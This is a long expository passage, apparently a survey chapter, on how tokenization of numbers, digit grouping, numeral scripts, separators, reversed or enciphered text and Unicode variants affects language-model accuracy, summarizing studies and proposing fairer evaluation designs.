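| | From the left (no commas) | From the right (commas) |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
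| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

With commas, chunks in the same position have the same place value: millions, thousands and ones. A model can add them pair by pair, since 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. (In other sums it may also have to carry a one from one chunk to the next.)

Without commas, adding the tokens pair by pair gives 1183, 153 and 6 after carrying. These are the right digits in the right order, but the answer's tokens are 118, 315 and 36. The 3 at the end of 1183 has to move to the start of the second token, and the 3 at the end of 153 to the start of the third.

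The shift is necessary because the answer has eight digits and the numbers in the problem have seven. The chunk 830 in the problem counts ten-thousands, while 118 in the answer counts hundred-thousands. If the answer also had seven digits, the chunks would line up even when the digits were grouped from the left.

Llama 3.1 also groups digits from the left, which affected the calculator that Dietz and Klakow (2025) built into it in *IGC*. Their first design aligned numbers by the last digit, as people do on paper, and caused significant problems. Aligning them by the first digit solved these problems.

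### What commas did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 random additions, ten for each combination of addend lengths from seven to nine digits. Each prompt included up to eight solved examples in the same format as the problem. With eight examples, GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of the problems without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

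The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems and controlled the length of the answer. When the numbers had no commas, the model made 56 mistakes in the 900 problems whose answer was as long as one of the two numbers, and 367 mistakes in the 400 problems whose answer was longer than both (8.25% accuracy). With commas, it made 25 mistakes in all 1,300 problems.

In 600 of the 900 easier problems, the two numbers had different lengths, so their chunks didn't line up. The model still solved at least 90% of these. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the answer and the longer number, rather than from misalignment in general.

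The errors were also consistent in position. In 365 of the 400 harder problems, GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the worked sum, the fourth digit is the 3 that has to move into the next token. The wrong digits varied widely, and the correct token was among the model's five most likely choices only about half the time, as expected if it were guessing among ten digits. A model that could not add at all would be unlikely to fail so regularly at one position.

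### What the controls rule out

Commas group the digits, but people also often write large numbers with them, so the gain might come from familiarity with the format. To test this, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or number signs, as in 8#302#080. GPT-3.5 did about as well with these as with commas. Spaces and full stops are standard separators in some countries, but hardly anyone groups digits with dollar signs or number signs, so familiarity can't explain much of the gain.

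Commas also add tokens, and each extra token gives the model more computation before it finishes the answer. To control for this, the researchers put separators in the wrong places, as in 830,208,0, which gives as many tokens as the correct commas but keeps the grouping from the left. Accuracy did not recover and often fell. This control is not decisive by itself, because such numbers look strange and the model sometimes "corrected" them by adding zeros at the end.

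A second version of the control added spaces around the plus and equals signs, which avoided strange numbers. The spaces lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 240, close to the 247 tokens of the version with commas, but did not restore accuracy either.

Two other explanations also fared badly. Outside the problems with a longer answer, accuracy did not depend on how many carries a sum required, so the errors don't follow the usual human sense of difficulty. Nor was there a strong pull towards common tokens. When GPT-3.5 made a mistake without commas, the wrong token was more common than the right one in 56% of cases, only slightly more than chance. (Singh and Strouse estimated how common a token was from the order in which the tokenizer had learned it.)

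Together, the controls are strong evidence that digit grouping is the cause. The experiment in which Zheng and colleagues regrouped Llama's digits from the right without adding any characters also supports this.

### Restating the problem restores accuracy

Singh and Strouse also used the solved examples to show GPT-3.5 how to repeat a problem written without commas, adding the commas before answering. The model then did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Examples that put commas only in the answer helped less, so the full gain required commas in the problem too.

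To restate 8302080 as 8,302,080, a model has to recover all seven digits from the tokens 830, 208 and 0. GPT-3.5 could evidently do this and then add the numbers, but it failed to regroup the digits while producing the answer directly. This fits the weaker form of the access view, in which tokenization adds a step without making the text unreadable.

Tests of other models give mixed evidence about how well they can access the digits of a number. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) trained probes that recovered individual digits from the hidden states of two models that tokenize numbers differently. But in *Number Cookbook* (2024), models often made mistakes when asked to name a particular digit of a number.

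### How newer models group digits

Developers have not settled on one method. The groupings known for some recent models are as follows:

| Models | Digit grouping |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 | Up to three digits, from the left |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three digits, probably from the left |
| Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 | One digit at a time |
| Trinity Large | Up to three digits, from the right |

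The first three rows draw on *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) and *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, so Bie and colleagues inferred its grouping from its token counts, which rise by one for every three digits. The result may not hold for later versions, because Claude Opus 4.7 has a different tokenizer (Willison, 2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for grouping digits from the right.

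Singh and Strouse found that the benefit of commas was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they assume is a smaller model. Bie and colleagues looked for effects of digit grouping in models from 2025 by asking for sums of two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems per length. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so that its tokenizer produced only full three-digit tokens.

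Tokenization still affected GPT-5's arithmetic, though perhaps not in the same way as in GPT-3.5. Whatever their length, two numbers of equal length line up from the left, and the answer can be one digit longer. Alignment alone therefore wouldn't favour lengths that are multiples of three. Bie and colleagues suggest that mixing tokens with different numbers of digits causes trouble. They did not test whether commas would help.

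They also looked for answers that matched the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three digits, the length of a full token, while Gemini and Gemma usually shifted it by one. The models that used single-digit tokens tended to make more of these errors overall.

The tokens in the answer may matter as much as those in the problem. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers, using either one token per digit or one per number. They varied this separately for the problem and the answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved versions of each model:

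| Tokens in the problem | Tokens in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One per digit | One per digit | 100% |
| One per number | One per digit | 98.6% |
| One per digit | One per number | 98.9% |
| One per number | One per number | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from how the answer is tokenized, because models with the same answer format learned in similar ways over repeated training runs. A model that writes 578 as one token has to compute all three digits at once, while one that writes single digits can compute the later digits as it reaches them, and probes confirmed that it did. The accuracies in the table support the conclusion less clearly, since the two mixed models scored almost the same.

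Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported how the models tokenized numbers, while 69% compared models that tokenize numbers differently without saying so.

### Other numeral scripts

The digits 0 to 9 have counterparts in many other scripts. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, 1729 is written १७२९. The place values are the same, so a person who knows the ten symbols can add the numbers in the usual way.

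Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested this on nine models with 336 problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They wrote each problem in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts. Two reading checks asked the models to name the script and to convert numbers into ordinary digits. The four larger models mostly passed:

| Model | Named the script | Converted the number |
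|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 77% |

Among the five smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B converted 62% of the numbers and Gemma 3 4B converted 33%, but the other three converted at most 4%. Those three models' wrong answers to the arithmetic problems therefore give almost no evidence of how well they do arithmetic.

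The larger models passed the reading checks, but their average accuracy on the arithmetic fell by about 66% to 87% when the problems used other scripts instead of ordinary digits. Evidently, a model that reads a number correctly when that is the whole task may still use it incorrectly in a calculation.

The instructions also told the models to answer in the same script as the problem, which neither reading check covered. A model could read both numbers and add them correctly but still fail because it wrote the wrong symbol or answered in ordinary digits. A separate task of converting ordinary digits into each script would have measured how often this happened.

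Reddy and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of script, fragmentation and prompt. They left out Gemini and five scripts because the scores were too low to analyse. Each additional token per digit lowered the log odds of a correct answer by 0.198, or the odds by about 18%. The scripts had much larger effects on the log odds, from −1.29 for Perso-Arabic to −3.54 for Chinese. Three extra tokens per digit would lower the log odds by less than half as much as Perso-Arabic, the script with the smallest effect.

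Rarity may explain part of the remaining penalty. Perso-Arabic digits made up 12.2% of the digits in samples of four large training collections, second only to ordinary digits, at 72.4%. But the penalty is only loosely related to rarity, since Kannada digits, at 0.2%, had about the same penalty as Devanagari digits, at 9.1%.

Naming the script in the prompt did not noticeably improve results. Writing the word for the operation, such as "plus", in a language that uses the script helped substantially. The most effective fix was to write the prompt in that language and include a key matching each symbol to its ordinary digit. This raised the log odds by 0.58, multiplying the odds by about 1.8, but it offset less than half of even the smallest script penalty.

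### Separators that change their meaning

Reddy and colleagues also kept the ordinary digits and changed only the punctuation. The penalties below are changes in log odds compared with the first row. The third column shows how common each convention was among the formatted numbers in the training samples.

| Convention | Example | Share of training samples | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma for groups, decimal point | 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 0 |
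| Thin space for groups, decimal point | 922 436.38 | 8.3% | −0.99 |
| Apostrophe for groups, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | 2.1% | −1.28 |
| Indian grouping, decimal point | 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | −1.34 |
| Thin space for groups, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | 10.2% | −1.46 |
| Full stop for groups, decimal comma | 922.436,38 | 6.6% | −2.26 |

Some of the larger models did at least as well with the first convention as with no separators, which agrees with Singh and Strouse's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did poorly with every convention.

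The first and last rows form a matched control. GPT-4o's tokenizer produces nine tokens for both 922,436.38 + 4,359 and 922.436,38 + 4.359, with the same digit chunks and only the commas and full stops exchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes 12 tokens for each. Fragmentation therefore can't explain why the last convention was the hardest.

Reddy and colleagues point out that in training data, digits grouped by full stops often come from IP addresses, which are not added together. The notation can also mislead readers, since most English speakers would take 4.359 to be a little more than four. They can tell that it means 4,359 only from the other number in the problem. A model that reads 4.359 as a decimal will get 922,440.739 instead of the intended 926,795.38.

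The researchers classified most of Claude's and GPT-4o's failures on this convention as arithmetic errors. But an answer of 922,440.739 would fall into that category even though the addition is correct. An evaluator can distinguish misreadings from arithmetic errors by working out in advance what answer each possible reading of the numbers would give.

Asking for the answer in the same format as the problem made the task harder. Two solved examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%. Hints that named the separators seem to have removed most of the penalty for answering in the same format. In Reddy and colleagues' regression, that penalty was 0.79 without the hint and 0.08 with it, although they describe the hints' effect as negligible.

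### Numbers in words

Writing a number in words changes the task as well as the tokens. In words, 8302080 is "eight million three hundred and two thousand and eighty". The solver has to combine nine words into one quantity and supply zeros that have no word of their own. But "million" and "thousand" mark place values and divide the number where commas would, so it's hard to predict whether words should help or hurt.

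Writing a small number as a word instead of in digits makes almost no difference to whether a model solves a problem. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested five systems on 1,000 pairs of problems that differed only in whether a number from 2 to 12 was written in digits or as a word. Each system solved just one of the two versions in at most three pairs. The words from "two" to "twelve" are common and probably take one token each, so this result doesn't extend to numbers in the millions.

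*NUMCoT* (2024) has a better design for larger numbers. It tests converting words into numerals, and numerals into words, as separate tasks, with numbers up to the trillions. If a model solves a problem written in digits but fails the same problem written in words, its conversion score can indicate whether parsing the words is a likely cause.

The Chinese numbers in Reddy and colleagues' published prompts include characters for hundred, thousand and ten thousand, so they resemble number words more than strings of digits. They also group digits by four instead of three. These differences may be one reason Chinese had the largest penalty, and they make it unfair to compare Chinese with scripts that only replace the digit symbols.

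Some numbers written in words have more than one reading. "The sum of one hundred and five thousand" could mean 100 + 5,000 or be an unfinished phrase about 105,000. "Billion" means a thousand million in modern English, but its counterparts in several European languages mean a million million. A model may get such a problem wrong only because it chose a different reading.

Number words also leave out the operations that connect them. "Twenty-three" means 20 + 3, while "three hundred" means 3 × 100. People learn to apply such rules to unfamiliar number systems, but Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* that models struggled with puzzles that required this. Those puzzles test whether a model can infer a notation, which is a different capability from adding.

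### Fractions and scientific notation

Atta-Duncan also compared decimals with fractions, and ordinary numbers with scientific notation, in which 8230 becomes 8.23 × 10³. All five models scored far lower with scientific notation, mostly because the software that checked the answers accepted 8.23e3 but not 8.23 × 10³. The prompt didn't tell the models which form to use.

After a correction for this, the effects varied from model to model:

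| System | Loss with scientific notation | Loss with fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (4-bit version) | 9.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B (8-bit version) | 11.3 points | 8.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0 points | 9.3 points |

The two Qwen systems are the same model stored at different levels of precision. Mistral's accuracy fell most, from 98.0% to 69.9%, when problems gave lengths or volumes in smaller units, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m. In 265 of its errors, the answer was wrong by an exact power of ten. Converting units is part of solving such a problem, so these errors reflect more than difficulty reading digits.

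*Number Cookbook* reported average accuracies below 20% for fractions and scientific notation in 2024, even with numbers of one to four digits. Its models had to answer directly and its tasks were different, so the gap between its results and Atta-Duncan's doesn't measure progress. A model may also represent a number's size without using that information. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a simple probe recovered the size of numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation from Mistral-7B with an R² above 0.998, but the R² was only 0.51 for numbers from scientific papers.

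### Dates split into fragments

Dates combine several of these problems, because a tokenizer may cut across the year, month and day. Llama 3 splits 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, into 102, 716 and 06. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measured this with a fragmentation ratio:

F = 0.10·s + 0.10·d + 0.05·(N − N₀) + 0.30·θ.

Here s is 1 if the tokenizer splits a year, month or day and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if it loses the separators. N is the number of tokens the tokenizer produces, N₀ is the number in an ideal split, and θ measures how much the two sets of tokens differ.

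Accuracy fell as fragmentation rose, with a correlation of −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six models and six date formats. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comma experiments, because dates in 1606 or 2121 are also rarer than recent ones and the models differ in many other ways. Qwen's tokenizer has a fragmentation ratio of 0.55, against 0.29 for Llama 3's, yet Qwen2.5 7B scored higher on average than Llama 3.1 8B (57.1% against 50.3%).

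The models could also usually tell whether two differently formatted dates were the same. Even the weakest got 88% of these questions right, while scores for adding and subtracting days ranged from 24% to 65%. This suggests that reading the date was rarely the main obstacle to date arithmetic.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), supports a narrower claim. Greater fragmentation of dates went with lower accuracy in date arithmetic, very strongly in Hausa (correlation −0.97) but only weakly in English (−0.17). The study suggests that training data in widely used languages contains enough fragmented dates for models to learn to reassemble them.

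Bhatia and colleagues handled ambiguous dates well. The date 5/4/2025 can mean 5 April or 4 May, so their answer key for "10,000 days before 5/4/2025" includes both 18 November and 17 December 1997.

### Which changes are fair tests of arithmetic

A change to the numerals is a fair test of arithmetic if the model can be expected to know the notation and the problem has only one reasonable reading. Some changes meet this standard as they are, and others need adjustments:

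| Change | What it tests besides arithmetic | How to make the test fairer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard commas in English text | Very little | Use the same answer format with and without commas |
| Long numbers without commas | Regrouping digits, in some models | Let the model restate the problem first |
| Small numbers as words | Very little | No adjustment needed |
| Large numbers as words | Parsing the words and supplying zeros | Ask separately for the number in digits |
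| Other separators | Knowledge of regional conventions | Name the convention or give solved examples |
| Other scripts | Reading and writing the symbols | Supply a key and accept ordinary digits |
| Fractions, scientific notation or new units | Converting between forms | Score the conversion separately |

Plain digits were the harder format for GPT-3.5 (second row), which is easy to overlook because they look like the neutral way to write a problem. A test of long sums should therefore include both formats, with some answers longer than the numbers in the problem and some not.

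The lower rows can still be good tests for other purposes. A company that sells accounting software in Germany needs to know whether a model understands 922.436,38, and explaining the number format in every prompt would hide any failure to understand it.

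## Reversed and enciphered text

Reversing the letters of each word breaks up most of a text's familiar tokens, while reversing the order of the words keeps nearly all of them. The table shows both changes on two short texts, with spaces omitted. The first text uses the earlier toy vocabulary, and the second uses GPT-4's digit grouping.

| Version | "hat cat", toy vocabulary | "1200 - 34", GPT-4's tokenizer |
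|---|---|---|
| Original | hat, cat | 120, 0, -, 34 |
| Word order reversed | cat, hat | 34, -, 120, 0 |
| Characters of each word reversed | t, a, h, t, a, c | 002, 1, -, 43 |

Reversing the word order of a full sentence changes its tokens only slightly, because a word that moves to the front loses its leading space. The English news sentences used in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) averaged 19.7 tokens in normal order and 20.0 in reverse order.

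Backwards words fragment because the tokenizer learned from forwards text. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) compares a tokenizer τ with a second one, τ_T, that learned from the same text written backwards. The two are stable under reversal if

τ_T(T(s)) = π(rev(τ(s)))

for every text s. Here T reverses the characters, rev reverses the order of the tokens, and π pairs each token with its counterpart in the other vocabulary. The paper expects byte-pair encoding to come close to this with enough data. In the toy example it holds exactly: a corpus of "tah", "tac" and "tahc" produces the tokens "ta", "tah" and "tac", so "tah" is a single token again.

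Word reversal is a natural matched control for letter reversal. Both produce text that people rarely write, and both scramble an order that the reader may have to restore, but only letter reversal breaks up the words. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies both to its problems and explains the rule to the model in plain English. If a model solves a problem with its words reversed but fails when the letters are reversed, it probably has trouble handling the letters.

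The match is imperfect. The news sentences averaged about 99 characters, so letter reversal gives a model far more items to put in order. A model may also not need to restore the word order. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) cites earlier research in which shuffling the words hardly affected models' performance on some tasks.

### GPT-3 and backwards words

OpenAI's GPT-3 almost always failed to recover words spelled backwards. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports five tasks, each with 10,000 words, in which the model had to recover a common English word of 5 to 14 letters from a distorted version. The table gives accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt and with 100.

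| Distortion | Example | No examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols between the letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n (succession) | 8.3% | 67.2% |
| All but the first and last two letters scrambled | opoepnnt (opponent) | 8.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters cycled | lyinevitab (inevitably) | 3.7% | 37.9% |
| All but the first and last letter scrambled | criroptuon (corruption) | 2.3% | 15.1% |
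| Letters reversed | stcejbo (objects) | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Even the 0.4% may flatter the model, because the test included palindromes such as "kayak", which need no reversing.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" links the difficulty of its word-unscrambling tasks to tokenization. GPT-3's tokens covered about 0.7 of a word on average, so the model had to pull them apart to work with their letters. The paper also notes that scrambled and cycled letters require a search for the right word. GPT-3 scored by far the lowest on reversed words, even though each has exactly one solution and so requires no search.

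Fragmentation alone can't explain this ranking. Inserting random symbols probably breaks a word into more tokens than any other distortion, but that task was the easiest. The symbols separate the letters and keep them in order, whereas reversal changes the order and can leave several letters inside one token. The scores therefore don't show whether GPT-3 failed at reading the letters or at rearranging them.

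Testing a model on a backwards word with spaces between its letters would help to separate these explanations, because the spaces expose the letters but the model still has to rearrange them. Commenters on a forum post, *gpt 3 and concept extrapolation*, informally tried similar tests. One found that spacing out the letters seemed to help with anagrams, and another reported success with InstructGPT, a later version, after also numbering the spaced letters. These were early recovery tests, but they used too few examples to measure an effect.

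Models probably need more than access to letters to reverse text. Building spelling into the embeddings did not help with reversal, so Rabe and colleagues conclude that the task also needs algorithmic reasoning.

*Unnatural Error Correction* showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could restore sentences almost perfectly even when all the letters in each word were scrambled. Scrambling changes the tokens drastically, so GPT-4 didn't need familiar tokens to recover the text. But a word is easier to unscramble in a sentence than on its own, because each recovered word makes its neighbours easier to guess, and a model can look for a likely sentence that fits the letters instead of working out every word separately.

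### Same rule, less likely answer

McCoy and colleagues tested how much models depend on this kind of help. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". People use it in online forums to hide spoilers.

The researchers kept the rule the same and varied how likely the decoded sentence was. They made three sets of 100 sentences and used GPT-2 to estimate each sentence's log probability (a lower number means a less likely sentence).

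| Set | Example | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences | Are they now building a bridge of their own? | −58 |
| The same sentences with unlikely words substituted | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? | −86 |
| The second set with the words shuffled, except the first and last | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | −145 |

GPT-4's accuracy differed across the three sets, whereas a program that applies the rule letter by letter would do equally well on all of them. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on the first and last sets for three tasks. Pig Latin, which moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", was tested on separate sentences.

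| Task | Average tokens in the input | Average tokens in the answer | Accuracy, likely answers | Accuracy, unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 46–47 | 20 | 51% | 13% |
| Decode Pig Latin | 41 | 18 | 83% | 28% |
| Restore reversed word order | 20 | 20 | 97% | 53% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the input is proportional to

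P(input | answer) × P(answer).

If a model had learned the rule perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would not affect which answer it gave. A model that has learned the rule imperfectly gives several answers some chance of fitting the input, so its output shifts towards the one that is more common in text. For example, if the model scores the fit of the letters at 0.6 for "owl" and 0.4 for "own", but "own" is 100 times more likely in that sentence, it will give "own" about 67 times the probability of "owl".

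McCoy and colleagues tested this directly by changing one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible one. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". It also changed "otters" to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the plausible word more often than the correct one. The researchers suspect that people would make some of the same mistakes. These errors are more informative than a low score because the theory predicts which wrong answer the model will give.

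### Why token boundaries can't explain the drop

McCoy and colleagues designed the sentences to minimize differences in tokenization between the sets. Each substituted word had as many letters as the word it replaced, and each new sentence had as many tokens as the original. The enciphered sentences were about equally improbable, with average log probabilities between −303 and −307.

They then checked the remaining differences with a logistic regression, which models the log odds of a correct answer as

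b₀ + b₁L_out + b₂L_in + b₃N_out + b₄N_in + b₅C,

where L_out and L_in are the log probabilities of the answer and the input, N_out and N_in are their token counts, and C is the number of characters. With these controls, the likelihood of the answer still had a clear effect on GPT-4, both for rot-13 (p < 10⁻⁷) and for word order (p < 10⁻¹¹).

Two texts with the same number of tokens can still split in different places, so the token counts are not a complete control. The shuffled sentences largely address this problem. They contain the same words as the second set, and rot-13 always turns a given word into the same string, so the enciphered words should split the same way in both sets.

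Restoring word order provides even better evidence. The words are in familiar tokens, and the task doesn't require identifying their letters, yet accuracy fell by 44 points, compared with 38 points for rot-13. If likely sentences helped only by letting a model correct misread letters, the fall should have been much smaller for this task.

None of this shows that tokenization is harmless in the cipher task. A model that misreads one letter can often correct it in an ordinary sentence, but not in a shuffled one, so unlikely answers may also reveal reading errors that the model makes, but corrects, in ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, but this check didn't cover the strange fragments that make up rot-13 text. They accept that tokenization may have made the task harder.

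GPT-4 decoded 51% of the rot-13 news sentences correctly but encoded only 21%, even though rot-13 is its own inverse and the same operation works in both directions. If reading broken tokens were the main obstacle, decoding should have been harder, because it puts the broken tokens in the input. The model seems to have had more trouble writing improbable text than reading it. Encoding also requires more than twice as many output tokens, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. But output length can't explain the smaller difference for word order, where GPT-4 scored 97% when it restored a reversed sentence and 86% when it reversed one, with about 20 tokens in the answer either way.

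GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the cipher's shift. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large collection of web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. Every shift produces unfamiliar strings and requires the same kind of work, so neither fragmentation nor difficulty explains this pattern. An evaluator who tested only rot-13 would have concluded that GPT-4 had a fairly general ability to decode shift ciphers.

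### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Written reasoning lets a model separate words into letters, as in SubTokenTest (which also includes a cipher task), so it should reduce any difficulty caused by tokenization. The follow-up study *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely ones. Accuracy followed the same trend when the model restored word order, and the model tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

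Rare ciphers had become much less of a problem with o1-preview. When the answers were likely text, the model did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, although it used far more tokens for the rarer shift of 12. When the answers were less likely, its accuracy was also lower for the rarer shift. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a bias towards likely text may affect the model as it writes its reasoning, or as it chooses between several lines of reasoning. They could not check this because OpenAI did not show o1's reasoning to users.

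GPT-4o's visible reasoning provides an example of how such an error can happen. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the model had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". The paper judges the reasoning correct despite the wrong final answer. GPT-4o therefore seems to have worked out the letters and then put them together as a real word, which fits the later-fault view. It decoded the second word correctly, perhaps because no familiar word was close enough to replace it.

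Names are also hard to guess from context. *CipherBank* (2025) finds that all the models it tested made many errors with names in two of its ciphers, including the Vigenère cipher, which changes the shift from letter to letter. The paper attributes the failures in these ciphers to weak symbolic reasoning and difficulty keeping track of distant parts of the text. A tendency to produce likely words could also contribute, since a sentence rarely determines which name belongs in it.

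Guo et al. (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that frontier models reasoned accurately in rot-13 but still struggled with less common ciphers, and that performance correlated with how often a cipher appeared in training data.

Output probability may matter less for current models than it did for o1-preview. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, reports that current chat models can read rot-13 even without extended reasoning. But he tested only one message, in ordinary English, so the test combined the most familiar cipher with a likely answer. A fair comparison would give the same models rarer shifts and shuffled sentences. Safety filters also paused his chat with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which an automatic scorer could easily record as an inability to decode the message.

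### When reversed text is a fair test

Reversed or enciphered text directly tests whether a model can apply an exact rule to symbols. Some of the correct answers should be unlikely words, such as "owl" where "own" would be expected. Otherwise, a model that partly follows the rule and guesses the rest will look more capable than it is.

Training can also confound the result. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of tasks for training reasoning models, includes reversing a sequence of words, with 3 to 8 words in one configuration and 25 to 50 in another. A model trained on this task but not on letter reversal may be better at reversing words for that reason alone, which makes comparing the two tasks a poorer control.

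If an evaluation is meant to measure mathematics or general reasoning, letter reversal also requires the model to recover the spelling, order the characters correctly and avoid substituting a more likely reading. This is especially hard with numbers. A model can often restore words from context, but the surrounding sentence may not show whether 0021 stands for 1200 or 1020. A single misplaced digit then leads to a wrong answer even if the mathematics is correct. Reversing the word order avoids this problem because it leaves 1200 intact.

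A model that solves an unfamiliar problem written backwards must have recovered enough of the text and done the mathematics. But if the problem is a well-known benchmark problem, the model might recognise a few fragments and recall the answer. The instructions should ask for the answer in ordinary text, since GPT-4's results suggest that writing in cipher is harder than reading it.

An evaluator can separate the main explanations by testing both kinds of reversal on both likely and unlikely sentences, asking the model only to restore the text. Lower accuracy with reversed letters, even in likely sentences, would suggest difficulty with spelling or sequencing. Lower accuracy with unlikely sentences, even when the words are intact, would suggest that the model tends to produce more likely text instead.

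## Unusual capitals and Unicode variants

People can easily read the word "Python" in capitals, full-width letters or the bold letters common in social media posts. Unlike reversal, these changes keep every letter in its place. But the bold letters are separate Unicode characters, not ordinary letters with formatting, so the tokenizer receives different text.

### Code points and bytes

Unicode, the standard for computer text, gives every character a number called its code point. Most software stores code points in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. Plain English letters take one byte, accented and Cyrillic letters usually two, most Chinese characters three, and many rarer symbols four. Unicode also contains several extra copies of the Latin alphabet, including full-width letters that match the width of Chinese characters and bold letters for mathematics.

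| Version | What changes | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Nothing | 6 |
| Pythоn | A Cyrillic о replaces the Latin o | 7 |
| Pýthon | ý is one character | 7 |
| Pýthon | y is followed by a combining accent | 8 |
| Py​thon | An invisible zero-width space follows the y | 9 |
| Ｐｙｔｈｏｎ | Full-width letters | 18 |
| 𝐏𝐲𝐭𝐡𝐨𝐧 | Mathematical bold letters | 24 |

If a tokenizer has no token for a character, it may use byte tokens instead, which is called byte fallback. The six-letter word in bold could then take up to 24 tokens, or fewer if the tokenizer has merged some of the bytes. All six bold letters start with the same three bytes, so only the fourth byte identifies the letter.

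Tokenizers without byte fallback can lose characters. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, turns the Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") into a single "unknown" token. The model cannot recover the word from that token, so an error caused by the missing word is clearly an input-processing failure. Byte fallback preserves all the information, but the model may not have learned to use it.

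### What normalization can and cannot undo

Software can apply Unicode normalization, which converts variants of a character to a common form, before tokenizing text. The NFC form joins a letter and its combining accent into one character where possible, and NFD separates them. NFKC does the same as NFC but also replaces many special characters with plain ones.

| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
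|---|---|---|
| e followed by a combining accent | é as one character | é as one character |
| 𝐏𝐲𝐭𝐡𝐨𝐧 | Unchanged | Python |
| ⒫ (p in brackets, one character) | Unchanged | (p), three characters |
| x² | Unchanged | x2 |
| 3½ | Unchanged | 31⁄2 |
| Cyrillic о | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width space | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A simple recovery test is to normalize the styled question with NFKC and see whether the model now answers it, but NFKC can also change the question. "Solve x² = 9" becomes "Solve x2 = 9", and "3½" becomes "31⁄2", or thirty-one halves. To guard against this, an evaluator can first apply NFKC to the original question. The test is safe if the original stays the same and the styled version normalizes to exactly the same text.

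NFKC does not convert look-alike letters, such as Latin o and Cyrillic о, into one another because they are different letters. Detecting them requires a separate list of confusable characters. NFKC also leaves capitals unchanged.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Each has about one billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Models whose tokenizers shared a token started with the same embedding for it.

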